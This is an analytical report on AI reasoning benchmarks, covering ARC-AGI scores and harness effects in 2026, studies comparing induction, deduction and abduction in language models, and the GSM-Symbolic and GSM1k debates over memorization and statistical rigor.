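The scores from June to November 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the score for Poetiq, a system that refines a model's answers, comes from IntuitionLabs. The competition winners' scores don't show the best AI could do at the time, because entries must run offline and winners must publish their code. NVARC used a model with only 4 billion parameters, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning score cost $0.20 per task. Poetiq more than doubled that score about a month after the competition closed.

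Scores rose just as steeply within the competition. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the results the foundation released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that he won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Progress here did not require a large model either. A model with 76 million parameters, smaller than the first GPT, scored 35.69% on a separate public leaderboard.

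ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the best models. Ten entries on ARC Prize's results page have the same score, 98.5%. The hidden set had 100 tasks when ARC Prize tested o3, so each entry fell only one or two tasks short of a perfect score. These models may all fail the same task, or its official answer may be open to dispute.

The puzzles still separate weaker models from stronger ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which the results page dates to October 2026, scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 had scored 95% a month earlier, but anyone who tested only Nemotron could have concluded that current models can't infer rules from grids.

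The puzzles may also be more familiar to models than they once were. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt presented the grids only as arrays of numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model's reasoning still used ARC's color code, with green for 3 and magenta for 6. This strongly suggests that its training data included ARC material.

*ARC-AGI-3* goes further and argues that frontier models have probably practiced on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A developer could have a model write new tasks, solve them and check the solutions, and then train on the reasoning that worked. The color code is evidence of exposure, but not of practice on that scale. If the paper is right, scores above 90% still show that models can solve new puzzles of this type, but are much weaker evidence that they would cope with an unfamiliar type of problem.

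### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is so easy that random moves sometimes complete it, while later levels combine everything the player has learned.

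The games test more than induction. A player has to gather its own examples by acting, guess the goal, form a rule, plan with it, and remember what happened 200 moves ago. A low score could result from a weakness in any of these.

The score depends on how many actions a model uses compared with people. For each completed level, it is

**level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%**

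If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. (The paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, but its printed formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%.) Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not count against the model.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one-fifteenth of the score and the last for a third, so a model that completes only the first four can get at most 67%. The overall score is the average across games.

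The score reflects how efficiently a model plays as well as which levels it completes, so it is not the share of games solved. A model that completed every level of every game but took three times as many actions as the human baseline would score 11%. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model after it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The paper calls this effect negligible, because finishing so slowly would earn at most 4% anyway. But a model that gets stuck on an early level also loses its chance at the later ones, which carry more weight.

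### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans. About ten members of the public tried each candidate game at a test center in San Francisco, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. The description therefore does not mean that a typical person solves them all.

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports how people did on the 25 public games. All ten players who tried r11l completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35. Across all 25 games, players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on ARC-AGI-3's own scale. The hidden games, which ARC Prize uses for its official scores, are harder.

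The 100% is therefore a group result, like the 91.4% human baseline on αNLI, which came from a majority vote. It also partly reflects how the games were chosen. The foundation tested 414 candidate games and excluded or revised any that too many people failed. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to contain tasks people can do and machines can't, but a model that scored 50% would be doing about as well as an average visitor to the test center.

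The number of human actions in the formula also depends on which player is chosen as the baseline. At first, ARC Prize used the second-best player on each level. But in at least one game, the lowest action count could depend on a lucky early choice, so one player could set a baseline that others had no fair chance of matching. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median player. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a strong player could make up for one poor level.

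ARC Prize reports that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point. The effect on a single level can be far larger. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 30, the score of a model that took 40 would rise from 25% to 56%. The median also covers only players who completed the level, so on a level that six in ten people fail, it doesn't describe how the typical person performs.

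### One model, two scores

ARC Prize published these scores on the hidden games between March and September 2026:

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | Standard | 0.50% |
| Before July | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's own test | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
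| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |

(GPT-5.5's result appears in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the one for Opus 5 in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).)

The launch paper attributed the near-zero scores to limits in reasoning, exploration, revising hypotheses and planning. It also reported that on one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that specially built harnesses don't carry over to new games, which is a fair reading of the second result. But the first result shows that a score of zero did not always mean that the model was incapable of playing the game well.

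When OpenAI looked into the low score of GPT-5.6 Sol, it found a more general problem with the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the model lost sight of its oldest moves too.

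OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it already used in its products. One kept the model's private reasoning between moves. The other, called compaction, summarized a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much as before.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The comparison doesn't show which model was better, because Opus 5 had played the hidden games. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones.

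When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it in both ways. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes that it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
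|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the scores to compare are 62.7% and 98.6%. The six adapter scores are all within about three points of each other and don't rise steadily with effort, so the 99.9% probably owes a little to luck.

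With the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with its reasoning switched off as it did at low effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to think in its visible notes, which are kept for the next move. At low effort, it may do more of its thinking in private, where it is not kept.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It argues that models have all the information they need to solve a game, and that deciding what to write down is part of the task. The foundation believes that a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should manage under these conditions. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% should be compared with 62.7%. Many outlets, including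 TNW, had instead compared it with 99.9%, and so counted the change of harness as progress in the model.

OpenAI had already argued for the adapter in July. Its models are trained to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its products run them that way, so a test that removes that reasoning measures the model in a condition few users would choose. Chollet largely accepted this. He objected to harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can switch on. He acknowledged that companies' different settings make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly.

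The human tests are another reason to take the adapter score seriously. People had no code or notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The adapter score is the better measure of whether Astra can learn these games, because a model that fails with the standard harness may only have lost what it had worked out. The standard score is better for measuring progress since GPT-5.6 Sol, and it is closer to what a company should expect if its own software discards the model's reasoning between steps.

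An older model can score even higher with a harness written for the games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.35%. When the model scored below 80 on a game, the researchers reran the game at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which somewhat inflates the figure. Chollet's rule would exclude such a harness from the official scores. Even so, much of the ability that seemed from ARC-AGI-3 to be missing in July was already present and could be drawn out with a suitable harness.

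The December results have the same split. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's results page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter, which would put it behind GPT-6.2. The harness therefore seems to affect which company leads as well as the scores.

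That results page lists all its ARC-AGI-3 scores in one column without naming the harness, so GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6's 99.95% look like results from the same test. Someone who used the page to measure two months of progress would repeat the mistake that TNW described.

The competition for open-source systems is further behind. Its ARC-AGI-3 winner in 2026, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

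### A forecast about efficiency

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI would continue to use actions less efficiently than people, and that even a model that could finish a game might need far more exploration than a person. The forecast was reasonable when the leading systems worked by trial and error. The two best entries in a 2025 preview competition had tried as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination.

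Astra proved the forecast wrong within six months of the launch. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, when run with the provider adapter at maximum effort. ARC Prize has since corrected its view. It still expects brute-force methods to waste actions, but has found that frontier models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

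Astra used moves more efficiently than the human testers, but it cost much more. It had no limit on how long it could reason between moves, and its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The price of a run like Astra's will probably fall.

ARC Prize also declined to call Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many problems outside them. A new version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test whether systems can create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

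### Rules stated in words

All three ARC tests avoid language, so they don't show whether models are equally good at inferring rules from text. InAbHyD, Sun and Saparov's benchmark of invented categories, partly addresses this question. It requires the model to state the rule it has inferred, whereas ARC requires only the right grid.

InAbHyD's newest results are for GPT-5.4, which also scored 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. GPT-5.4 did well in InAbHyD's smaller worlds, so the 0.2% is poor evidence that it could not do induction. InAbHyD supplies all the observations at once, whereas a player of the ARC-AGI-3 games has to collect them over hundreds of moves and remember them.

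Newer models did better than older ones on InAbHyD, as they did on ARC, but they still score well below the maximum on its larger worlds. GPT-5.4 is several generations behind the models that now score above 95% on ARC-AGI-2, so the results can't show whether the rapid gains on grids and games during 2026 extend to rules expressed in words.

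## Studies that compare the three kinds of reasoning

Claims such as "language models are good at deduction and weak at induction" come mostly from studies that gave the same models one or more tests of each kind of reasoning and compared the scores. One of the first was *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT* (Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023), which concluded that ChatGPT was better at deduction than at induction. It used about 30 questions from each dataset, and several later studies copied its design.

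### Thirty questions per dataset

*Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (Shahriar, Lund and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on 30 questions from each of five datasets. It compared the results with scores that López Espejel and colleagues published in 2023 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions, with the same prompts. The table shows how many of the 30 each model got right.

| Model | EntailmentBank (deduction) | bAbI task 15 (deduction) | CLUTRR (induction) | bAbI task 16 (induction) | αNLI (abduction) |
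|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25 | 26 | 2 | 14 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 30 | 11 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 30 | 17 | 30 | 27 |

On αNLI, Wilson's formula gives 95% confidence intervals of 46–78% for GPT-3.5, 66–93% for GPT-4 and 74–97% for GPT-4o. The sample gives fair support only for the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. If those two models were equally good, a gap of eight or more questions, as observed, would turn up about 3% of the time. A gap of six or more, as between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, would turn up about 14% of the time. The two-question gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is no evidence that either model is better. Researchers would need about 400 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (83% against 90%).

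The models all answered the same questions, although these calculations treat them as if they had answered different ones. A question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive, but it requires each model's individual answers, not just the totals.

The αNLI questions also came from the training portion of the dataset. The dataset's makers filtered the test questions for difficulty but not the training questions, so a score of 27 out of 30 is not directly comparable with results on the official test.

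GPT-4o's induction results in the table are mixed. It got every question right on bAbI task 16, but only 17 of 30 on CLUTRR, a set of stories about family relationships. Shahriar and colleagues call its results on the inductive tasks "flawless", which is true only of the bAbI task. The gap between these two scores is larger than any gap between GPT-4o's deduction and abduction scores. The perfect bAbI score should also be read with caution, because only the model's first answer counted and it sometimes gave a different one when asked the same question again.

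Samples of 30 are even less suited to detecting small effects. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Quantifying the Capabilities of LLMs across Scale and Precision*, followed Bang and colleagues' sampling to test whether reasoning is harmed by quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 needs an estimated 42 gigabytes, compared with 168 at 16 bits. Averaged over many reasoning tasks, the Llama 2 models lost little accuracy, while results on bAbI were mixed. But a model that lost five percentage points would get only one or two fewer answers right out of 30, and chance could easily hide that loss or make it look like a gain, so the average over all the tasks is better evidence than the result on any one of them.

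In *Self-Consistent Narrative Prompts on Abductive Natural Language Inference*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on a much larger αNLI sample, all 3,059 test questions. It scored 71.1% (69–73%) when the prompt posed an ordinary multiple-choice question. The score rose to 74.4% (73–76%) when they told each story in six different orders, for example with the ending first, and took a majority vote over the six answers.

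Both figures lie inside the interval for GPT-3.5's 19 out of 30, so the studies don't conflict. But that interval also includes 50%, the score expected from guessing. Thirty questions are too few to rule out guessing or to show the effect of a changed prompt, but the full test can do both.

### Two rankings from one study

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?*, took more care over sample size. They sorted 15 existing datasets into five for deduction, two for induction, four for abduction and four that mix the types. For most datasets, ChatGPT answered either the whole test set or 1,000 questions. Google's Bard and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a successor to GPT-3, answered 100 questions from each dataset. A later version of the paper adds Llama 3.1, Mistral, GPT-4 and a Claude model, which is labelled Claude 3 in the text and Claude 3.5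 in the results table.

The researchers also scored the explanation given with each answer on whether it was correct, complete and free of unnecessary content. They called a response rigorous if the answer was right and the explanation was correct and complete.

This made a large difference on some datasets. On EntailmentBank, where a conclusion rests on a chain of facts, text-davinci-003 answered correctly 93% of the time but gave a rigorous response only 29% of the time. On αNLI, its score fell only from 74% to 68%. Xu and colleagues concluded that models are most rigorous in abduction, and suggested that reasoning backward prompts them to explain more. A simpler possibility is that a complete explanation on αNLI can be a single sentence, while one on EntailmentBank must include every link in the chain. A model that skips an obvious link is marked as not rigorous even if its reasoning was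 sound.

They also classified the errors in the faulty explanations. The model had picked the wrong facts in 33% of them, and in 27% it had used facts that the question contradicted or did not support. In a separate classification of the reasoning itself, 44% started from an unhelpful angle, 36% started well but then made a mistake, and 19% contained no reasoning. These figures pool many tasks and three early models. They are more useful than accuracy to someone trying to improve a model, because a poor starting point and a later mistake need different remedies.

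On the 15 existing datasets, the models did best at deduction, then abduction, then induction. This ranking matches the familiar claim, but only two of the datasets, bAbI task 16 and CLUTRR, tested induction. Text-davinci-003 scored 84% on bAbI task 16 and 6% on CLUTRR, so its weakness at induction came from CLUTRR, which uses stories about families.

Xu and colleagues then built a dataset of their own, NeuLR, with 1,000 questions for each type. Its content is neutral, so that a model can't use what it knows about the subject. The order of the three types changed, and for ChatGPT it also depended on whether the prompt included a solved example:

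| Model and prompt | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no example | 59.0% | 86.9% | 6.9% |
| text-davinci-003, one example | 69.4% | 89.6% | 18.5% |
| ChatGPT, no example | 85.2% | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| ChatGPT, one example | 69.1% | 68.6% | 6.7% |
| Bard, no example | 87.4% | 96.0% | 7.6% |
| Bard, one example | 93.1% | 92.6% | 9.5% |

The paper concludes that models did better at induction than at deduction on NeuLR, and worst at abduction. With one example, the three models did average higher on induction (84%) than on deduction (77%). With no example, their induction average was 66%, below the 77% for deduction, because ChatGPT scored very low on induction.

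When given no example, ChatGPT scored nearly six times as high on deduction as on induction. With one example, the two scores were practically equal. A rise from 15% to 69% is unlikely to be due to chance in samples of 1,000. ChatGPT could evidently solve many of these problems once it had seen a sample solution.

The very low abduction scores are also out of date. In the NeuLR task, a model must supply one missing fact that would make a given conclusion follow. In the survey by Salimi and colleagues, GPT-4o got 52.4% of 250 such questions right and GPT-5.4 got 70.8% (65–76%). The prompts differed from those in the earlier study, which may explain part of the rise.

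Some of the αNLI results in Xu and colleagues' paper are doubtful measures of ability. In the main comparison, ChatGPT scored 80.9% on 1,000 questions, at least six points higher than with any prompt Chan and colleagues tried. The choice of questions is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The prompts differed, and the two groups may also have tested different versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI updated repeatedly in 2023.

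The four models added later did far worse, scoring between 28% and 39%, well below chance. GPT-4 got 37% when answering directly, though it scored 83% in the 30-question studies. A model that lacked the ability would score near chance, so these results suggest a problem with the answer key, the prompt or the program that read the answers. If the key was reversed, for example, GPT-4's real score was 63%. The paper does not discuss these low scores.

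The comparison with earlier systems is also flawed. To make results comparable across datasets, the researchers divided each model's score by the best score from a specialized system. For αNLI they used BERT's 2019 score of 68.9%, which makes ChatGPT look 17% better than the best specialized system. But the top score on the leaderboard had reached 91.18% by 2022, and ChatGPT was 11% worse than that.

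### Unstable labels

Researchers also disagree about which datasets belong to which type. The clearest case is bAbI, a set of simple tasks from 2015. In Task 15, basic deduction, the model reads that sheep are afraid of wolves and that Gertrude is a sheep, and must answer what Gertrude is afraid of. In Task 16, basic induction, it reads that Lily is a swan, that Lily is white and that Greg is a swan, and must answer what color Greg is. White is only a reasonable guess, since Greg could be a black swan.

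*A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives almost exactly these two examples but swaps their labels. It also lists EntailmentBank as a test of induction. In Shahriar and colleagues' results table, the column for inductive bAbI questions is headed "task 15", although the text says the questions came from task 16.

Labeling errors like this can reverse a conclusion. With the usual labels, GPT-3.5 got 51 of 60 deduction questions right (85%) on EntailmentBank and bAbI, and 14 of 30 induction questions (47%) on bAbI. The survey's labels swap these scores, so GPT-3.5 appears to be good at induction and weak at deduction.

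Other disagreements can't be settled by checking the original dataset. Xu and colleagues define a mixed type of reasoning. In their example, the solver is told that James and Sophia are black crows and that Emily is a crow, and must work out Emily's color. They say the solver first infers by induction that all crows are black, then applies this to Emily by deduction. The swan question in bAbI task 16 has the same structure, yet they count that task as pure induction. Similarly, the maker of WHODUNIT, a collection of detective stories, presents identifying the culprit as deduction, but Salimi and colleagues regard it as abduction.

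This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. An arithmetic exam written in difficult English has poor construct validity if weak readers who can do the sums fail it. Its scores may be perfectly repeatable, and testing more students would make the results more precise, but they would still depend on reading ability.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half the benchmarks set out to measure abstract abilities, such as reasoning, without defining them clearly. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. The 30-question studies have both weaknesses, since they draw conclusions about "induction" in general and their tables give no confidence intervals.

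CLUTRR was reasonably labelled a test of induction when it was created, but that label may not suit chatbots. The model reads a story that gives some family relationships and has to work out another. For example, if Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Clara's father, Anna is Clara's grandmother. A network was meant to learn such rules from training stories, which is induction, and then use them on longer ones. A chatbot that takes the test without training on these stories has already learned what a grandmother is. It has to find the relationships in the text and apply familiar rules several times, which is closer to deduction.

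Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the number of steps is an important part of the difficulty. ChatGPT's accuracy on CLUTRR dropped sharply when a question needed more than two steps. A low score may therefore come from losing track of a long family tree, so it is weak evidence of whether a model can infer a new rule.

### Pooled medians

The survey by Salimi and colleagues gives the most precise-looking ranking, based on the median of published accuracy scores from three studies for each type of reasoning: 79.96% for deduction, 42.50% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. They advise caution because few experiments had tested the same models in the same way on more than one type.

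The main difficulty is that each median depends on which tests are in the pool. In one of the three studies, Xu and colleagues ran their later four models on each test with two prompts, which gave eight scores per dataset. The median score is 87% on bAbI task 16 and 27.5% on CLUTRR. The median of all 16 scores is 37.5%, which describes neither test well. If the pool had contained more easy tests like bAbI, the models would have appeared good at induction without answering any question differently.

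The tests also differ in how much a model can gain by guessing. The deduction pool includes RuleTaker, a true-or-false test, while three of the four abduction tests from Xu and colleagues require the model to write an answer, which it will almost never get right by luck. The answer format may therefore explain part of the difference between 80% and 42.5%. The fourth abduction test is αNLI, where the four models had scored below chance, so the abduction pool probably includes those doubtful results too.

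The pool also mixes T5 models fine-tuned for the task with GPT-4 and GPT-4o answering from a prompt. Studies that tried more combinations of model and method contribute more scores, so they influence the median more. The newest models date from 2024 and none is a reasoning model, although the survey appeared in April 2026.

Salimi and colleagues partly address this with a second comparison, which pairs each abduction score with a deduction or induction score from the same model and method. Many pairs combine a high deduction score with a low abduction score, which the researchers interpret as a sign that abduction requires fundamentally different capabilities. The pairing removes differences between models, but the questions in each pair still differ in subject, length and answer format, so the abduction questions may have been harder for reasons unrelated to the kind of reasoning they require.

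### The same sentences in both directions

A fairer comparison would use the same material for both types of reasoning. Abe and colleagues did this in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (March 2026), using Peirce's method of swapping the parts of a syllogism. Both versions of a problem might start with the rule that all things that were in the bag are white:

- Deduction: these balls were in the bag, so these balls are white.
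- Abduction: these balls are white, so perhaps these balls were in the bag.

The researchers wrote 27 sets of terms like this one and put each into eight logical patterns, which gave 216 problems in each direction. The model had to choose a statement, its negation or "neither". In both directions, "neither" was right for exactly half the problems. The table shows accuracy without examples and with eight solved examples in the prompt.

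| Model | Deduction, no examples | Abduction, no examples | Deduction, eight examples | Abduction, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8% | 31.0% | 46.3% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4 | 72.2% | 41.7% | 95.8% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 43.5% | 37.5% | 49.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 53.2% | 37.0% | 84.7% | 75.5% |

Every model did worse at abduction than at deduction under both prompts. For GPT-4 without examples, the intervals are 66–78% for deduction and 35–48% for abduction, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap. Compared with the pooled medians, these results are much better evidence that abduction was harder for these models.

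The breakdown by correct answer makes it less clear that GPT-4 was bad at finding explanations. When one of the two statements was a good explanation, GPT-4 chose it in 90 of 108 problems, or 83%. When the right answer was "neither", it got none of 108. In deduction, it got 48 of the "neither" problems right and all 108 of the others. It therefore got 66 more problems right in deduction than in abduction, and "neither" problems account for 48 of that difference. A program that always answered "neither" would have scored 50% on abduction, which is higher than GPT-4's score.

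Many of GPT-4's wrong answers were also valid deductions. Suppose the rule is that everything made in a certain restaurant is spicy, and the observation is that some cakes were made there. It follows that the cakes are spicy, but this doesn't explain why the restaurant made them, so the official answer is "neither". GPT-4 chose the deductive answer on all 27 problems of this form. Over the whole abduction test, its answers matched the answer key for deduction 51.9% of the time and the key for abduction, the correct one, only 41.7% of the time. It may have misunderstood the task, and the prompt could have encouraged this by asking it to judge "from a logical perspective".

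Eight examples should have cleared up such a misunderstanding, and they apparently did for the larger Llama 3, which went from 1% to 63% on the "neither" problems in abduction. Even with the examples, GPT-4 got only 3% of the "neither" problems right, and it became worse at the other problems. The difficulty was therefore not common to all language models of that generation, and it did not depend only on a model's skill at deduction.

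One feature of the design also favors deduction. When the rule or the observation contained "no" or "not", GPT-4 chose the negative statement about 70% of the time in both deduction and abduction. That statement was the right answer to half of these problems in deduction but only a sixth in abduction, so a model that tended to repeat negative words would score higher on them in deduction without any reasoning.

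The models were old by the time the paper appeared. The version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, and both Llama 3 models date from April 2024. The study also limited answers to ten tokens, which left no room for a chain of thought. Its conclusion that language models perform worse in abduction than in deduction is well supported for these four models answering immediately. That conclusion does not extend to reasoning models, which might detect when a statement follows from an observation but does not explain it. The 432 problems could test this with small changes: the same mix of answers in both directions, clearer instructions about what counts as an explanation, and time to reason before answering.

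## School arithmetic problems with changed names and numbers

Another way to test whether a model works out its answers is to change details of a question that should not matter. A model that reasons should score equally well whether a problem is about Oliver's kiwis or Mei's plums. In October 2024, researchers at Apple reported that most of the 25 models they tested scored lower when names and numbers were changed, and that adding one irrelevant sentence could cut a score by 65 points. They suggested that language models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning. However, chance and harder arithmetic explain much of the drop from changing names and numbers, and some of the "irrelevant" sentences may have looked relevant to a sensible reader.

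### One problem in three versions

The original problems come from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Here is one of them, shortened, with two altered versions:

1. Sophie has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. She buys a tube of bouncy balls and now has 62 toys. How many balls were in the tube?
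2. Omar has 57 blocks, 43 stuffed animals and 28 stacking rings. He buys a tube of bouncy balls and now has 250 toys. How many balls were in the tube?
3. The same as Omar's problem, except that six of the stuffed animals are a bit smaller than the rest.

The answers are 14, 122 and 122. A model that had memorized "14" would get Sophie's problem right but Omar's wrong. A model that subtracted every other number from the total would get both right, but would answer 116 to the third problem because it would also subtract the number of small animals.

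The comparison is fair only if the new numbers are no harder to work with and the added detail is irrelevant. Critics of the Apple study have questioned both.

### Apple's 5,000 variants

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 sets of 100 problems. They tested models ranging from a Gemma with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. Each prompt included eight solved examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. They also made another set, GSM-NoOp (short for "no operation"), by adding a sentence that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer.

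| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers lowered scores by a median of about six points across all 25 models. The paper says that every model's score fell, but its results table shows higher scores for three, including o1-mini. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

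Other versions of the problems had one or two extra clauses that did affect the answer, such as a further price cut partway through a phone call. Gemma2-9b-it fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one extra clause and 41.8% with two. This drop is weaker evidence about reasoning, because longer problems are harder for anyone. o1-preview had no comparable drop, scoring 95.4% with one extra clause and 94.0% with two.

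Adding irrelevant details to the problems lowered every model's score. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. This is a claim about how models produce their answers, but the evidence for it consists of differences between scores. Apple researchers later drew similarly broad conclusions from long puzzles.

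### New questions to check for memorization

Contamination could explain a drop without any such general claim. GSM8K's questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a model may have seen them in training. Its score on the original questions would then overstate its ability, and its score on new questions would be lower because it would reflect the model's real level.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) had tested this more directly five months before the Apple paper. The researchers' employer, Scale AI, paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. The researchers matched the set to GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. They checked the match with people who had not written the problems. Some tried to pick out the one new problem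 among four old ones and succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Others solved about four problems in 15 minutes from either set.

The worst models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the frontier models of the time did about equally well on both. Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of GSM8K's test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops (a rank correlation of about 0.6), as one would expect if they had memorized some of the text. The check on αNLI instead searched the training data for overlapping text.

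But memorization did not account for most of the correct answers. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of memorization. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this type whether or not it has seen the old ones.

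GSM-Symbolic's problems have been public for two years, so later models may have trained on them too. One way around this is to have a program generate new problems for every test, which *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) does for algorithmic tasks.

### Chance and larger numbers

Apple's comparison relies on a single score from 100 original problems. Gemma2-9b-it got 87 of them right, and Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 92%. Its average on the altered problems, 79.1%, is just inside that interval.

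*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) tested whether each of the 25 models performed differently on the altered problems. It found no significant change in 21 of them. Three did significantly worse (Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1), and Llama3-8b did significantly better.

Two of these four exceptions may come from a mistake in Apple's table. It lists the same score (25.6%) and the same spread on the altered problems for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b also share a score. Perhaps someone copied one version's results into the other's row.

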